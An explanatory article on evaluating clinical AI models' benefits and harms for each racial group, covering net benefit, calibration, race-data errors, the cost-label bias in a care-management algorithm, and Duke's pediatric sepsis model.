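# Weighing the benefits and harms of a clinical AI model for each racial group, from design to use

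## What a group-by-group assessment of a clinical model involves

A clinical model is an equation or an AI system that turns information about a patient into a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation for use in care. These models range from a few lines of arithmetic to neural networks that read scans. Researchers mostly evaluate them on all patients together. A group-by-group assessment examines how a model helps and harms patients in each racial group, compared with what would have happened to them without it. Such assessments are uncommon. *Fairboard* (2026), a study of software that outlines brain tumours on scans, reports that the US regulator has authorised more than 1,000 AI medical devices and that formal checks across patient subgroups are rare.

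### From a predicted risk to a decision

ADNEX is a typical clinical model. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied it to 894 women, 434 of whom turned out to have a malignant tumour. They counted a woman as high-risk if her predicted risk was 10% or more. That gave four possible results:

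- 414 women were high-risk and had cancer (true positives). They would get the larger operation they need.
- 164 were high-risk and had a benign tumour (false positives). They would get a larger operation for nothing.
- 296 were low-risk and had a benign tumour (true negatives).
- 20 were low-risk and had cancer (false negatives). They would get too little surgery.

The 10% is the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which doctors offer the intervention. It is a medical judgement that cannot be derived from statistics. When asked about ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

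Choosing a threshold also sets how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. If ten patients each have a 10% risk of a disease, one of them has it. A doctor whose threshold is 10% would be equally content to treat all ten or none, and so must think that the benefit to the one patient equals the total harm to the other nine. The harm of a false positive is therefore a ninth of the benefit of a true positive. For any threshold t, this ratio is t/(1 − t), the odds at the threshold, which is 1/19 at 5% and 2/3 at 40%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and must convert one currency into the other to calculate profit. The threshold provides the exchange rate between harm and benefit.

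The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and his co-authors imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. Its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug prevented two heart attacks in ten, the two would be equal at a 5% risk. Using a single threshold for everyone therefore assumes that the balance between the treatment's benefit and harm is the same in every group, which may or may not be true.

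### Net benefit, one group at a time

With the exchange rate settled, help and harm fit into one number, the net benefit:

NB = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. The result is in true positives per patient. For ADNEX it is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44, which is equivalent to finding 44 cancers in every 100 women with no unnecessary operations.

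That result is less impressive when compared with the comparator, meaning what would happen without the model. Nearly half the women in this sample had cancer, so giving all of them the advanced operation already scores 0.43. The model adds between one and two true positives per 100 women. Treating no one always scores zero. To be worth using, a model has to beat both of these simple policies and any tool the clinic already has.

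Now suppose that a hospital uses some other model, at a 10% threshold, for two racial groups. The numbers are invented.

| Per 10,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 300 |
| False positives | 900 | 3,600 |
| False positives × 1/9 | 100 | 400 |
| Net result, in true positives | +300 | −100 |

Compared with treating no one, the model helps group A and harms group B. If B makes up a tenth of all patients, the pooled result is 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 100, or +260 per 10,000. A hospital that looked only at the pooled result would adopt the model and never learn about the harm to B. The pooled result would stay positive until B made up three quarters of the patients.

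Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives the rule that a model beats treating no one exactly when the share of flagged patients who have the disease is higher than the threshold. In group A that share is 400 of 1,300, or 31%. In group B it is 300 of 3,900, or 7.7%, which is below the 10% threshold. The model therefore does worse than treating no one in group B, because the patients it flagged there were not, as a group, at high enough risk to justify the intervention.

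This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the disease. Every flagged patient in group B had a predicted risk of at least 10%, so good calibration would mean at least 390 cases among those 3,900 people, but there were 300. Because the model overestimates risk in group B, it flags too many patients, and a smaller share of those flagged have the disease. When a model underestimates risk, people who need treatment fall below the threshold and go without it.

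The most common measure of model quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), would not pick this up, because it measures only whether patients with the disease tend to get higher scores than patients without it. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues suggest plotting calibration separately for each subgroup as one way to check fairness. Poor calibration matters when it moves patients across the decision threshold, but it is not always harmful. The women in the ADNEX sample had 23% more cancers than the model predicted, yet using the model was still better than both simple policies at every reasonable threshold.

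Whether the model harms group B also depends on the comparator, which is the care the group gets now. Suppose 500 in every 10,000 of its members have the disease. Treating all of them would then score 500 − 9,500/9, or about −556. If the hospital currently treats no one in the group, the model's score of −100 means it does harm. If the hospital currently treats everyone, the same score is a large improvement.

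### How far to trust a pooled figure

*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of the pooled figure. Averaging net benefit over groups assumes that a true positive is worth the same in each. If treatment does more good in one group, that group's true positives should count for more, and an average that ignores this can favour the wrong policy.

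The real example uses sex, not race, but the algebra is the same. SCORE2 is a European model that predicts heart attacks and strokes. At a 3% threshold, compared with giving everyone cholesterol-lowering drugs, it loses 0.00160 in net benefit among men and gains 0.00345 among women. With equal numbers of each, the average is a gain of 0.00092. But a meta-analysis found that the drugs cut risk by 28% in men and only 15% in women, so a true positive among men is worth about 1.87 times as much as one among women. The model still has a positive total after this weighting, though not by a wide margin, since a ratio above 2.16 would reverse the result. The 3% threshold was chosen because the results for men and women differ in direction there, so the example is not an overall assessment of SCORE2. When the change in net benefit has the same direction in every group, no reweighting can reverse the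 total.

When the same check is applied to the invented hospital, the total turns negative only if a true positive is worth 27 times as much in group B as in group A. The pooled conclusion that the total is positive is therefore extremely robust, but group B is still worse off, so checking the total does not replace checking each group.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg made a serious case against splitting the data in a 2017 letter, which Wang and colleagues discuss. They argued that subgroups often have little data, that evidence for treating them differently should be compelling, and that evaluators should therefore start with the whole population. Sample size requirements partly support their argument. Early guidance on testing a model recommended at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. If 5% of group B have the disease, a study needs 2,000 to 4,000 patients from group B, and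 20,000 to 40,000 in total if the sample mirrors the hospital. Many validation studies are far smaller, including the ADNEX one, which had 894 women.

Still, sparse data on group B leave its results uncertain, so they don't justify acting on the pooled figure, which amounts to assuming that group B does as well as the average. Wang and colleagues accept the pooled analysis as a starting point when subgroup estimates are imprecise, but add that fairness may justify checking minority groups even if they are too small to change the overall result. Pooling data across hospitals can also hide disparities. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), an audit of software that outlines breast tumours on scans, found severe ethnic disparities at particular sites that disappeared in the combined data.

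### When to ask

Calculating net benefit requires patients whose outcomes are known, so nobody can do it for a model that does not exist yet. By the time the data are available, the developers have made most of the important choices. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing a model's life into six stages and listing "points to consider" about race at each. The table summarizes these points.

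| Stage | What happens | Some of the points on race |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone decides what the model is for | Does it meet a pressing need of each group? What are its risks and benefits for each? |
| Population | Developers settle whose data to use | What do the racial categories mean here, and do they carry over to other places and times? |
| Data | Developers collect, label and clean records | Do the data represent every group? How reliable is the record of race? |
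| Development | Developers train the model | Which definition of fairness suits this use? What explains any differences between groups? |
| Validation | Evaluators test it on new patients | Are its effects on outcomes and costs acceptable, and better than those of other interventions? |
| Deployment | Clinicians use it | Does it work for each group at this site, and does it go on working? |

The stages are not strictly sequential, and developers can return to an early stage because of a finding at a later one. Were and colleagues want developers to ask about the relative risks and benefits for each racial group throughout the life cycle. Most importantly here, they want developers to begin at the purpose stage (the first row), so that they catch problems "before they arise and compound in effect". One of their examples is an equation that overestimated kidney function in Black patients and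 so delayed their referral to specialists.

At the purpose stage the answer can only be rough, but developers can already gather some of the inputs for the later calculation. They can ask how much the intervention helps patients in each group and how much harm it causes when it is unnecessary. They can find out what care each group gets now, which is the comparator. They can also ask whether the outcome they plan to predict, the label, means the same thing in every group. If it does not, the counts of true and false positives will be wrong, and the error will not be visible in the formula's result.

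Nobody can fill in the formula properly before the validation stage. For this stage, Were and colleagues favour a "silent" trial, in which the model runs on a hospital's real patients but staff do not see its output. They also ask for a comparison with other proven interventions, a wider comparison than statisticians normally make. A model might do better than treating no one in group B and still be a worse use of money than longer clinic hours, for example.

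Were and colleagues give no formula of their own. Where risks and benefits differ between groups, they recommend deciding by consensus, but they don't say what should happen if consensus fails, and they concede that systematic ways of ranking the needs of different groups are lacking. In the invented hospital, for every 10,000 patients, the members of group A gain 270 and the members of group B lose 10. Net benefit measures the gain and the loss, but a committee would still have to judge whether the trade is acceptable. Were and colleagues also say that their framework still has to be tried on real cases, so for now it is best read as a checklist.

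### What race measures, and how badly hospitals record it

All of this assumes that we can tell who belongs to group A and who belongs to group B. Race is a social category that does not map onto discrete genetic groups, and Were and colleagues warn developers not to use it as a stand-in for genetic variation. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. In 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for federal agencies, added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its list.

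Race imperfectly tracks how people live and how others treat them. It is associated with income, neighbourhood, language, education and access to care. In one study that Were and colleagues cite, a model of deaths in hospital made better predictions for Black patients once its developers added information of this kind. So a lower net benefit in one racial group shows that the model serves that group less well, but it doesn't show why, and biology is a poor first guess at the reason.

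The recorded category is often wrong as well. Researchers generally treat a patient's own answer as the gold standard, but clerks have often filled in the field by going on surname or appearance. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, collected the evidence on American records. In one New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on file. Among patients who entered their own, 66.5% gave an answer that differed from their record. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked the parents of 4,333 children and found that the recorded race exactly matched the parents' answer for 41% to 78% of the children, depending on the health system. They conclude that errors this large cast doubt on findings of disparity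 and on findings of no disparity.

*Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* quotes a comparison of health records with patients' own reports, in which the records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. Suppose the invented hospital's records have the same error rates for group B, and the errors are unrelated to who is ill. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 belong to B, and the records place 709 of them there, along with 108 members of A. The measured result for "group B" is then about −47 per 10,000 instead of the true −100, so fairly ordinary recording errors hide about half the harm. If more than a quarter of the patients recorded as B really belonged to A, the harm would appear as a benefit.

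In real data, errors in recorded race and ethnicity do not always shrink a difference between groups. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* compared rates of severe childbirth complications in Florida. At the state level, misclassification made the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women look too high. At the hospital level, it made the rates for White, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander women look too low, most of all for Hispanic women.

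Delays in recording race can also distort the assessment. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) followed 5.3 million American adults in primary care whose race was eventually recorded. It was recorded late for more than 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half. The paper then reconstructed the data an analyst would have had just after the first quarter of 2018, when 59% of the patients in that analysis had a race on file. Patients whose race was recorded late tended to be older and sicker, so most of the early estimates were too low. For instance, the estimated rate of diabetes testing among Hispanic patients was 5.56 percentage points too low. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points.

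These are rates of diagnosis and testing, not of model performance, but a hospital that monitors a model by racial group every quarter would be working with the same incomplete records. Guessing the missing entries from names and addresses doesn't solve the problem. The standard method works worst for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, one of the smallest groups. Gosciak and colleagues scored it at 67.5 for them and 93.6 for Hispanic patients, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

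### Are the categories too crude to use?

Some scholars would drop racial categories from medical research altogether, or replace them with genetic ancestry or with direct measures of racism and poverty. They are right that a label such as "Asian" covers people with very different lives and health, and that using it in research can lend it a scientific standing it does not deserve. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), who work with such data, also call the conventional categories "reductive and prone to inaccuracy" in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, but in the next sentence they call valid data on race and ethnicity essential to work on health equity.

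Supporters of recording race argue that unequal harm continues when hospitals stop recording it, but becomes impossible to find. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) states that when the labels are missing, an audit "can no longer say who benefited, who was harmed". Tsalidis and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can judge whether training data is representative without some scheme of categories.

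For assessment, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Much of the objection concerns race as an input, where a crude label affects what an individual patient is offered. Sorting the results by race afterwards changes no one's prediction, and a developer can do it even for a model that never uses race. Tsalidis and colleagues, who take no side on race as an input, mention this kind of check as one reason to have data on race.

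The objection still has some force here. A broad category such as "Asian" also pools different communities, so its results can hide harm to one of them, just as the hospital's total hid the harm to group B. Tsalidis and colleagues recommend finer categories, and some hospitals in a project they describe already offer more than 100 subcategories of ethnicity. But finer categories contain fewer patients. If a disease affects 5% of a hospital's 2,000 Asian patients, the hospital has about 100 cases, which is barely enough to test a model on the whole group and too few to test it on any subgroup.

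## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Developers choose a model's label before they have any results to check, and a poor choice can leave one racial group with less help even though the model passes routine tests. The best-known example comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive and therefore scarce, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

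*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The paper does not name it, but the newsletter mlib, in *The doctor's blind spot*, attributes it to Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year. The health system treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care-management programme. The health system referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

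### The same score for sicker patients

Unlike most researchers who study commercial algorithms, these researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the later health records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

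Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how this affected selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The often-quoted 46.5% comes from a simulation, and a better model would not achieve it. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance. It also moved only Black patients up and only White patients down, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff stayed there. The models the researchers trained give a better estimate of what changing the label can do. The one that predicted chronic conditions selected a group that was 26.7% Black, compared with 14.1% for the one that predicted cost.

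### Why an accurate model ranked Black patients too low

Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients were sicker. However, it cost $1,801 less when comparing patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when comparing patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

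Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other possible causes, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Suppose, for illustration, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for an equally ill Black patient. A model predicts these costs perfectly, and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more. A White patient then qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. More data or a more powerful algorithm would not close this gap, because the model already predicts cost perfectly.

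The real algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who compared predicted with actual spending would have passed the model. But if care costs less for Black patients at every level of illness, Black patients must be sicker than White patients with the same expected cost, so a model calibrated for cost cannot also be calibrated for health.

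Net benefit would not have exposed the problem either if the evaluator had also used cost as the label. In the invented example, care for a Black patient with four conditions costs $6,400. The formula counts that patient as a true negative, although it counts an equally ill White patient as a true positive.

A simple count of places would also have been falsely reassuring, because Black patients were sicker on average. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, but would have made up 29.2% of those enrolled if the same number of places had gone to the patients with the worst predicted health.

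### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving out race. The models differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

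| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The chronic-conditions model finds fewer of the most expensive patients than the total-cost model, which is a drawback for an organisation that cares only about total spending. But it captures almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2%, compared with 18.7%), which is the part that a care-management programme might reduce.

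The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but trained the model to predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of future cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test, and in 2019 putting an improved version into use was still a goal.

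The repair took little work because it needed no new patients or statistical techniques. Constructing the index required medical knowledge and some experimenting, but the developers already had the data. A check using even less data might have prompted the repair. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, compared the same three labels by race using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and presents this as enough to identify the label that produces the least bias.

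Correcting the scores at the point of care worked much less well. Doctors could choose which referred patients to enrol, and they had information that the algorithm lacked. Their choices produced a programme that was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have produced 26.9%. A new label also doesn't help patients who missed out for years under the old score, unless the health system goes back to find them.

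### Objections to the study

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, stresses that the findings concern a single algorithm at a single academic centre. This is a fair concern about the hospital data, but the manufacturer's own national analysis largely addresses it. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) also found that care-management models trained on a nationally representative survey inherited the same kind of bias, which is independent evidence that the mechanism is general. The original findings are less informative about other racial groups because the main analysis compared only Black and White patients.

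Another defence is that cost was the right thing to predict. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers do want to find expensive patients to reduce spending, so cost is their outcome of interest. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice seemed reasonable, because saving money was one of the programme's aims. But they argue that these programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a better label than total cost even for a purely financial purpose, and that change alone raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

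The replacement label, a count of conditions, also has faults. It ignores how severe each condition is, a difficulty that Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI's Biases* raises about defining need, and it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but most of all among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, possibly because they have less access to doctors. If Black patients at this hospital also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Missed diagnoses therefore cast more doubt on the remedy than on the finding, which the laboratory results also support.

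A more basic limit is that the study measured who was offered help, not what the help achieved. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This is plausible, but some patients may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, while others with fewer conditions may respond well. To estimate the programme's benefit for each racial group, researchers would have to measure its effect in each one.

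*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) more broadly criticizes explanations that cover only the model. Standard explanation tools would have shown that cost mattered to the score, but not why equally ill patients cost different amounts. The criticism is right. Replacing cost as the label does not remove the barriers behind that difference, but it does stop the algorithm from withholding extra care because of their effects on cost.

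### What to ask before building a model

The case suggests three questions for the purpose stage, when developers can still change the label easily.

- **What good does the model hand out?** "High-risk patients" is too vague an answer, because it leaves open what they are at risk of. Here the good was closer supervision of chronic illness, and the patients who stood to gain were those whose illness was likely to get worse without it.
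- **Who lacks that good now?** Black patients at this hospital had more illness than White patients but fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. They also had nearly twice as many emergency visits. Both figures suggest that they were missing some of the routine care that the programme could provide.
- **Does the label track the good equally in each group?** A developer can compare patients who have the same recorded need and see whether the label differs by race. This comparison produced the $1,801 gap, and it requires health records and costs but no model. Researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades before the 2019 study, so a search of the literature would have raised the concern too.

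To answer the last question, the developer has to measure need with something other than the proposed label. No single measure is perfect, so it helps to use several. The case against the cost label is strong because diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure all supported it.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, compares a model's "ideal target" with its "actual target". *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes its advice to concentrate on the target, because a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". The inputs still have some effect, however. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the same case, training simple and complex models to predict cost and testing how well they identified patients who would have at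 least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors could improve both accuracy and equity, since information that helps a model predict spending may make it worse at finding sick people. This is useful for a hospital that has only cost data, but a better label addresses the problem more directly.

### Whether the industry has changed

In written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee in February 2024, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many products that predict cost were still being sold as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). The original product may be an exception. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the 2019 study, held a webinar, *The Power and Promise of AI for Health Equity*, in which a speaker said that the product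 had since been redeveloped.

There seems to be no public count of how many products still use a cost label, and more recent evidence is indirect. There is clearly demand for such tools. In a 2025 interview with KBIA, a public radio station at the University of Missouri, a researcher said that finding high-risk patients who may need follow-up after leaving hospital was the second most common use of AI in hospitals. Researchers also still build models to predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, compared predicted with observed costs by race to look for bias. This comparison can show whether the cost predictions are accurate for each group, but the 2019 algorithm would have passed the same check.

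Obermeyer asked the senators to make public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithms predict. He also wanted the algorithms tested for accuracy on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. (He co-founded Dandelion Health, which offers such tests for free.) An honestly described cost model could pass these tests, so a hospital would still have to recognise that cost is the wrong label for its purpose. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, gives that responsibility to the leaders who buy the software and provides an equity checklist for them to complete before purchase.

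## A childhood sepsis model and a delay found before launch

In autumn 2019, soon after the study of the cost-predicting algorithm appeared, a team at Duke University began building a model to warn of sepsis in children. In sepsis, the body overreacts to an infection and attacks its own organs. About 75,000 American children develop it each year, and about 7,000 of them die. Antibiotics work well if doctors give them early, but the first symptoms, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, can also be signs of a common cold. The model would assess every patient every 15 minutes.

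Mark Sendak, one of Duke's lead data scientists, had just read the 2019 study, and his team defined the label carefully. Billing codes for sepsis were easy to get but often incomplete, so the team spent a month defining sepsis from vital signs and laboratory tests instead. Prizant, Saleh and colleagues compared the two in *Evaluation of a Digital Phenotype for the Early Recognition of Pediatric Sepsis*. Of 28,399 hospital stays by children at Duke between November 2016 and April 2023, 718 had a billing code for sepsis, while 3,104 met the new definition. The new definition is broad, and only 30% of those 3,104 stays also met an established research definition. For the first 18 months, the team also checked after every change that the model found sepsis equally well in children of different races and ethnicities.

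### What the checks had missed

In autumn 2022, Ganga Moorthy, a research fellow in children's infectious diseases at Duke, showed the developers that, among children who turned out to have sepsis, doctors in their own hospital had taken longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children than for White children. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, reports a delay of 60 to 120 minutes but not the number of children compared. Sendak saw at once that the delay could have entered the model's training data, and later asked how the team had missed it.

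Moorthy suggested two causes: waits for interpreters, and doctors taking illness more seriously in White children. Neither has been easy to confirm from other hospitals. Rimawi, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Time to Provider for Patients With a Non-English Language Preference*, studied 262,203 adult visits to one emergency department. Patients who preferred another language waited a median of 13 to 15 minutes to see a clinician, against 11 minutes for English speakers. The difference is real but far short of an hour, so language could explain Duke's delay only if most of the time was lost after a clinician first saw the child. *Triage Temperature and Timeliness of Sepsis Interventions in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, a study of 385 patients, found no significant link between Hispanic ethnicity and the time to antibiotics. The delay may therefore be partly specific to Duke.

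### How a late diagnosis becomes a late warning

Suppose, using invented times, that two equally ill children, both already septic, arrive at noon. Doctors test child A promptly and child B two hours later. The developers train a model to predict whether a child's record will show sepsis within the next two hours.

| | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives with sepsis | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Record first shows sepsis | 14:00 | 16:00 |
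| Training data treat a warning as correct from | 12:00 | 14:00 |
| Model that has learned the delay gives its warning | 12:00 | 14:00 |
| Warning time before the recorded onset | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Wait from arrival to warning | None | 2 hours |

The training data label child A "yes" at noon and child B "no." If enough children like B have late records, and something in the data distinguishes them from children like A, the model learns to warn about them late. A preferred language could be enough to distinguish them, even if ethnicity is not an input, and so could the absence of a blood test, which itself results from the delay.

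An evaluator who tests this model against the same records will find nothing wrong, because each child gets a warning two hours before the recorded onset. A model that warned about both children at noon would even look less accurate, because its early warning for child B would count as a false positive. To find the problem, the evaluator needs a starting point that does not depend on when doctors acted. This could be the time of arrival, or the time each child first had sepsis as judged by a panel of physicians who read the charts.

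Recorded times can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the disease. In 2018, Duke's emergency department placed a senior physician at triage, where staff first sort patients by urgency. Moorthy, Pung and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Association of Physician-in-Triage with Improved Pediatric Sepsis Care*, found that this made the first examination 14 minutes earlier on average. Orders for blood cultures came 1.1 hours sooner and antibiotics 1.5 hours sooner, according to Relias Media's *Fewer Delays in Sepsis Treatment via Provider in Triage Model*. This staffing change shifted recorded times by about as much as the gap Moorthy reported between Hispanic and White children.

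The same weakness affects a much more widely used model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a tool for adults made by the records company Epic, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. Their definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, meaning that staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. They found no major differences in the model's AUROC across racial and ethnic groups. But the timing of the sepsis label depends on when staff act, so this comparison cannot rule out that the model learned a delay. They also compared the timing of warnings with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, but that sign was an order for antibiotics, a culture or a blood test, which also comes late if the doctor is slow.

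### What Duke found and what it changed

*AI in medicine needs to be carefully deployed to counter bias* (Michigan Public, 2023) reports that Duke's team spent eight weeks working out how each possible cause of delay would appear in the data and testing its effect. They concluded that the model did not predict sepsis any later for Hispanic children, so they had nothing to fix. According to Tradeoffs, Sendak's best guess is that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the model to learn the delay.

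This is only partly reassuring. Hispanic children accounted for 414 of the 3,104 stays that met Duke's definition. If that was too few for the model to learn a delay, it may also have been too few for the team to detect a small one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested audit methods on synthetic patients. They point out that an audit may find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. In their experiments, a method for diagnosing the source of a disparity classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they applied it to the wrong features, it found none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output indicated the failure.

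The main change was to the team, which Sendak planned to expand to include anthropologists, sociologists, patients and community members, who might think of causes that data scientists would not. He also said he was sure that algorithms already in use elsewhere were diagnosing Hispanic patients late, though he could not name one. His claim is plausible given the mechanism, but it is still conjecture.

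### Eight decision points

By then Duke was also helping to write a general procedure. Its researchers belong to the Health AI Partnership, a network of health systems and other organisations. The partnership had interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, and found no consensus on how to judge whether a tool would widen health inequities. In February 2023 it brought 77 people together to work on the question. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting procedure, HEAAL, in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*.

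HEAAL covers five domains. Accountability means that named people answer for the tool's effects. Fairness concerns how the tool and the care around it affect different groups. Fitness for purpose includes whether a simpler rule would be enough. Reliability and validity concern whether predictions are consistent and accurate, and transparency concerns what the hospital tells staff and patients. The developers dropped a sixth domain, policy and regulation, because no single set of steps suited every use and every US jurisdiction.

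The steps follow eight decisions that a hospital makes when it adopts a tool, with 37 steps for an existing tool and 34 for a new one. The counts below come from *Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim and Sendak, 2024). The table's last column applies each decision to a childhood sepsis model.

| Decision point | Steps, existing tool | Steps, new tool | For a childhood sepsis model |
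|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the problem | 2 | 2 | Ask clinicians and families which children get a late diagnosis |
| 2. Define the tool and its use | 13 | 5 | Look for the delay in local records; choose the label |
| 3. Set measures of success | 2 | 2 | Decide whether to hold the gap steady or shrink it |
| 4. Design the workflow | 4 | 4 | Agree who answers a warning and how they reach an interpreter |
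| 5. Gather evidence | 6 | 11 | Test by group on past records, then on live ones |
| 6. Roll out | 4 | 4 | Train staff, inform families and collect their feedback |
| 7. Monitor | 3 | 3 | Follow warnings, staff responses and outcomes by group |
| 8. Update or retire | 3 | 3 | Retrain the model, switch it off or extend it to another site |

A hospital that adopts an existing tool has more steps at the second point because it must examine someone else's training data before choosing the tool. A hospital that builds its own model does most of that work at the fifth point.

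The first two points would have mattered most for the sepsis model. Following them, the hospital would have read the research on who gets worse care, talked to people who know patients' experience, and then looked for the same problem in local records. Moorthy's comparison of blood-test times was this kind of work, but the developers learned of it only after they had been building the model for nearly three years.

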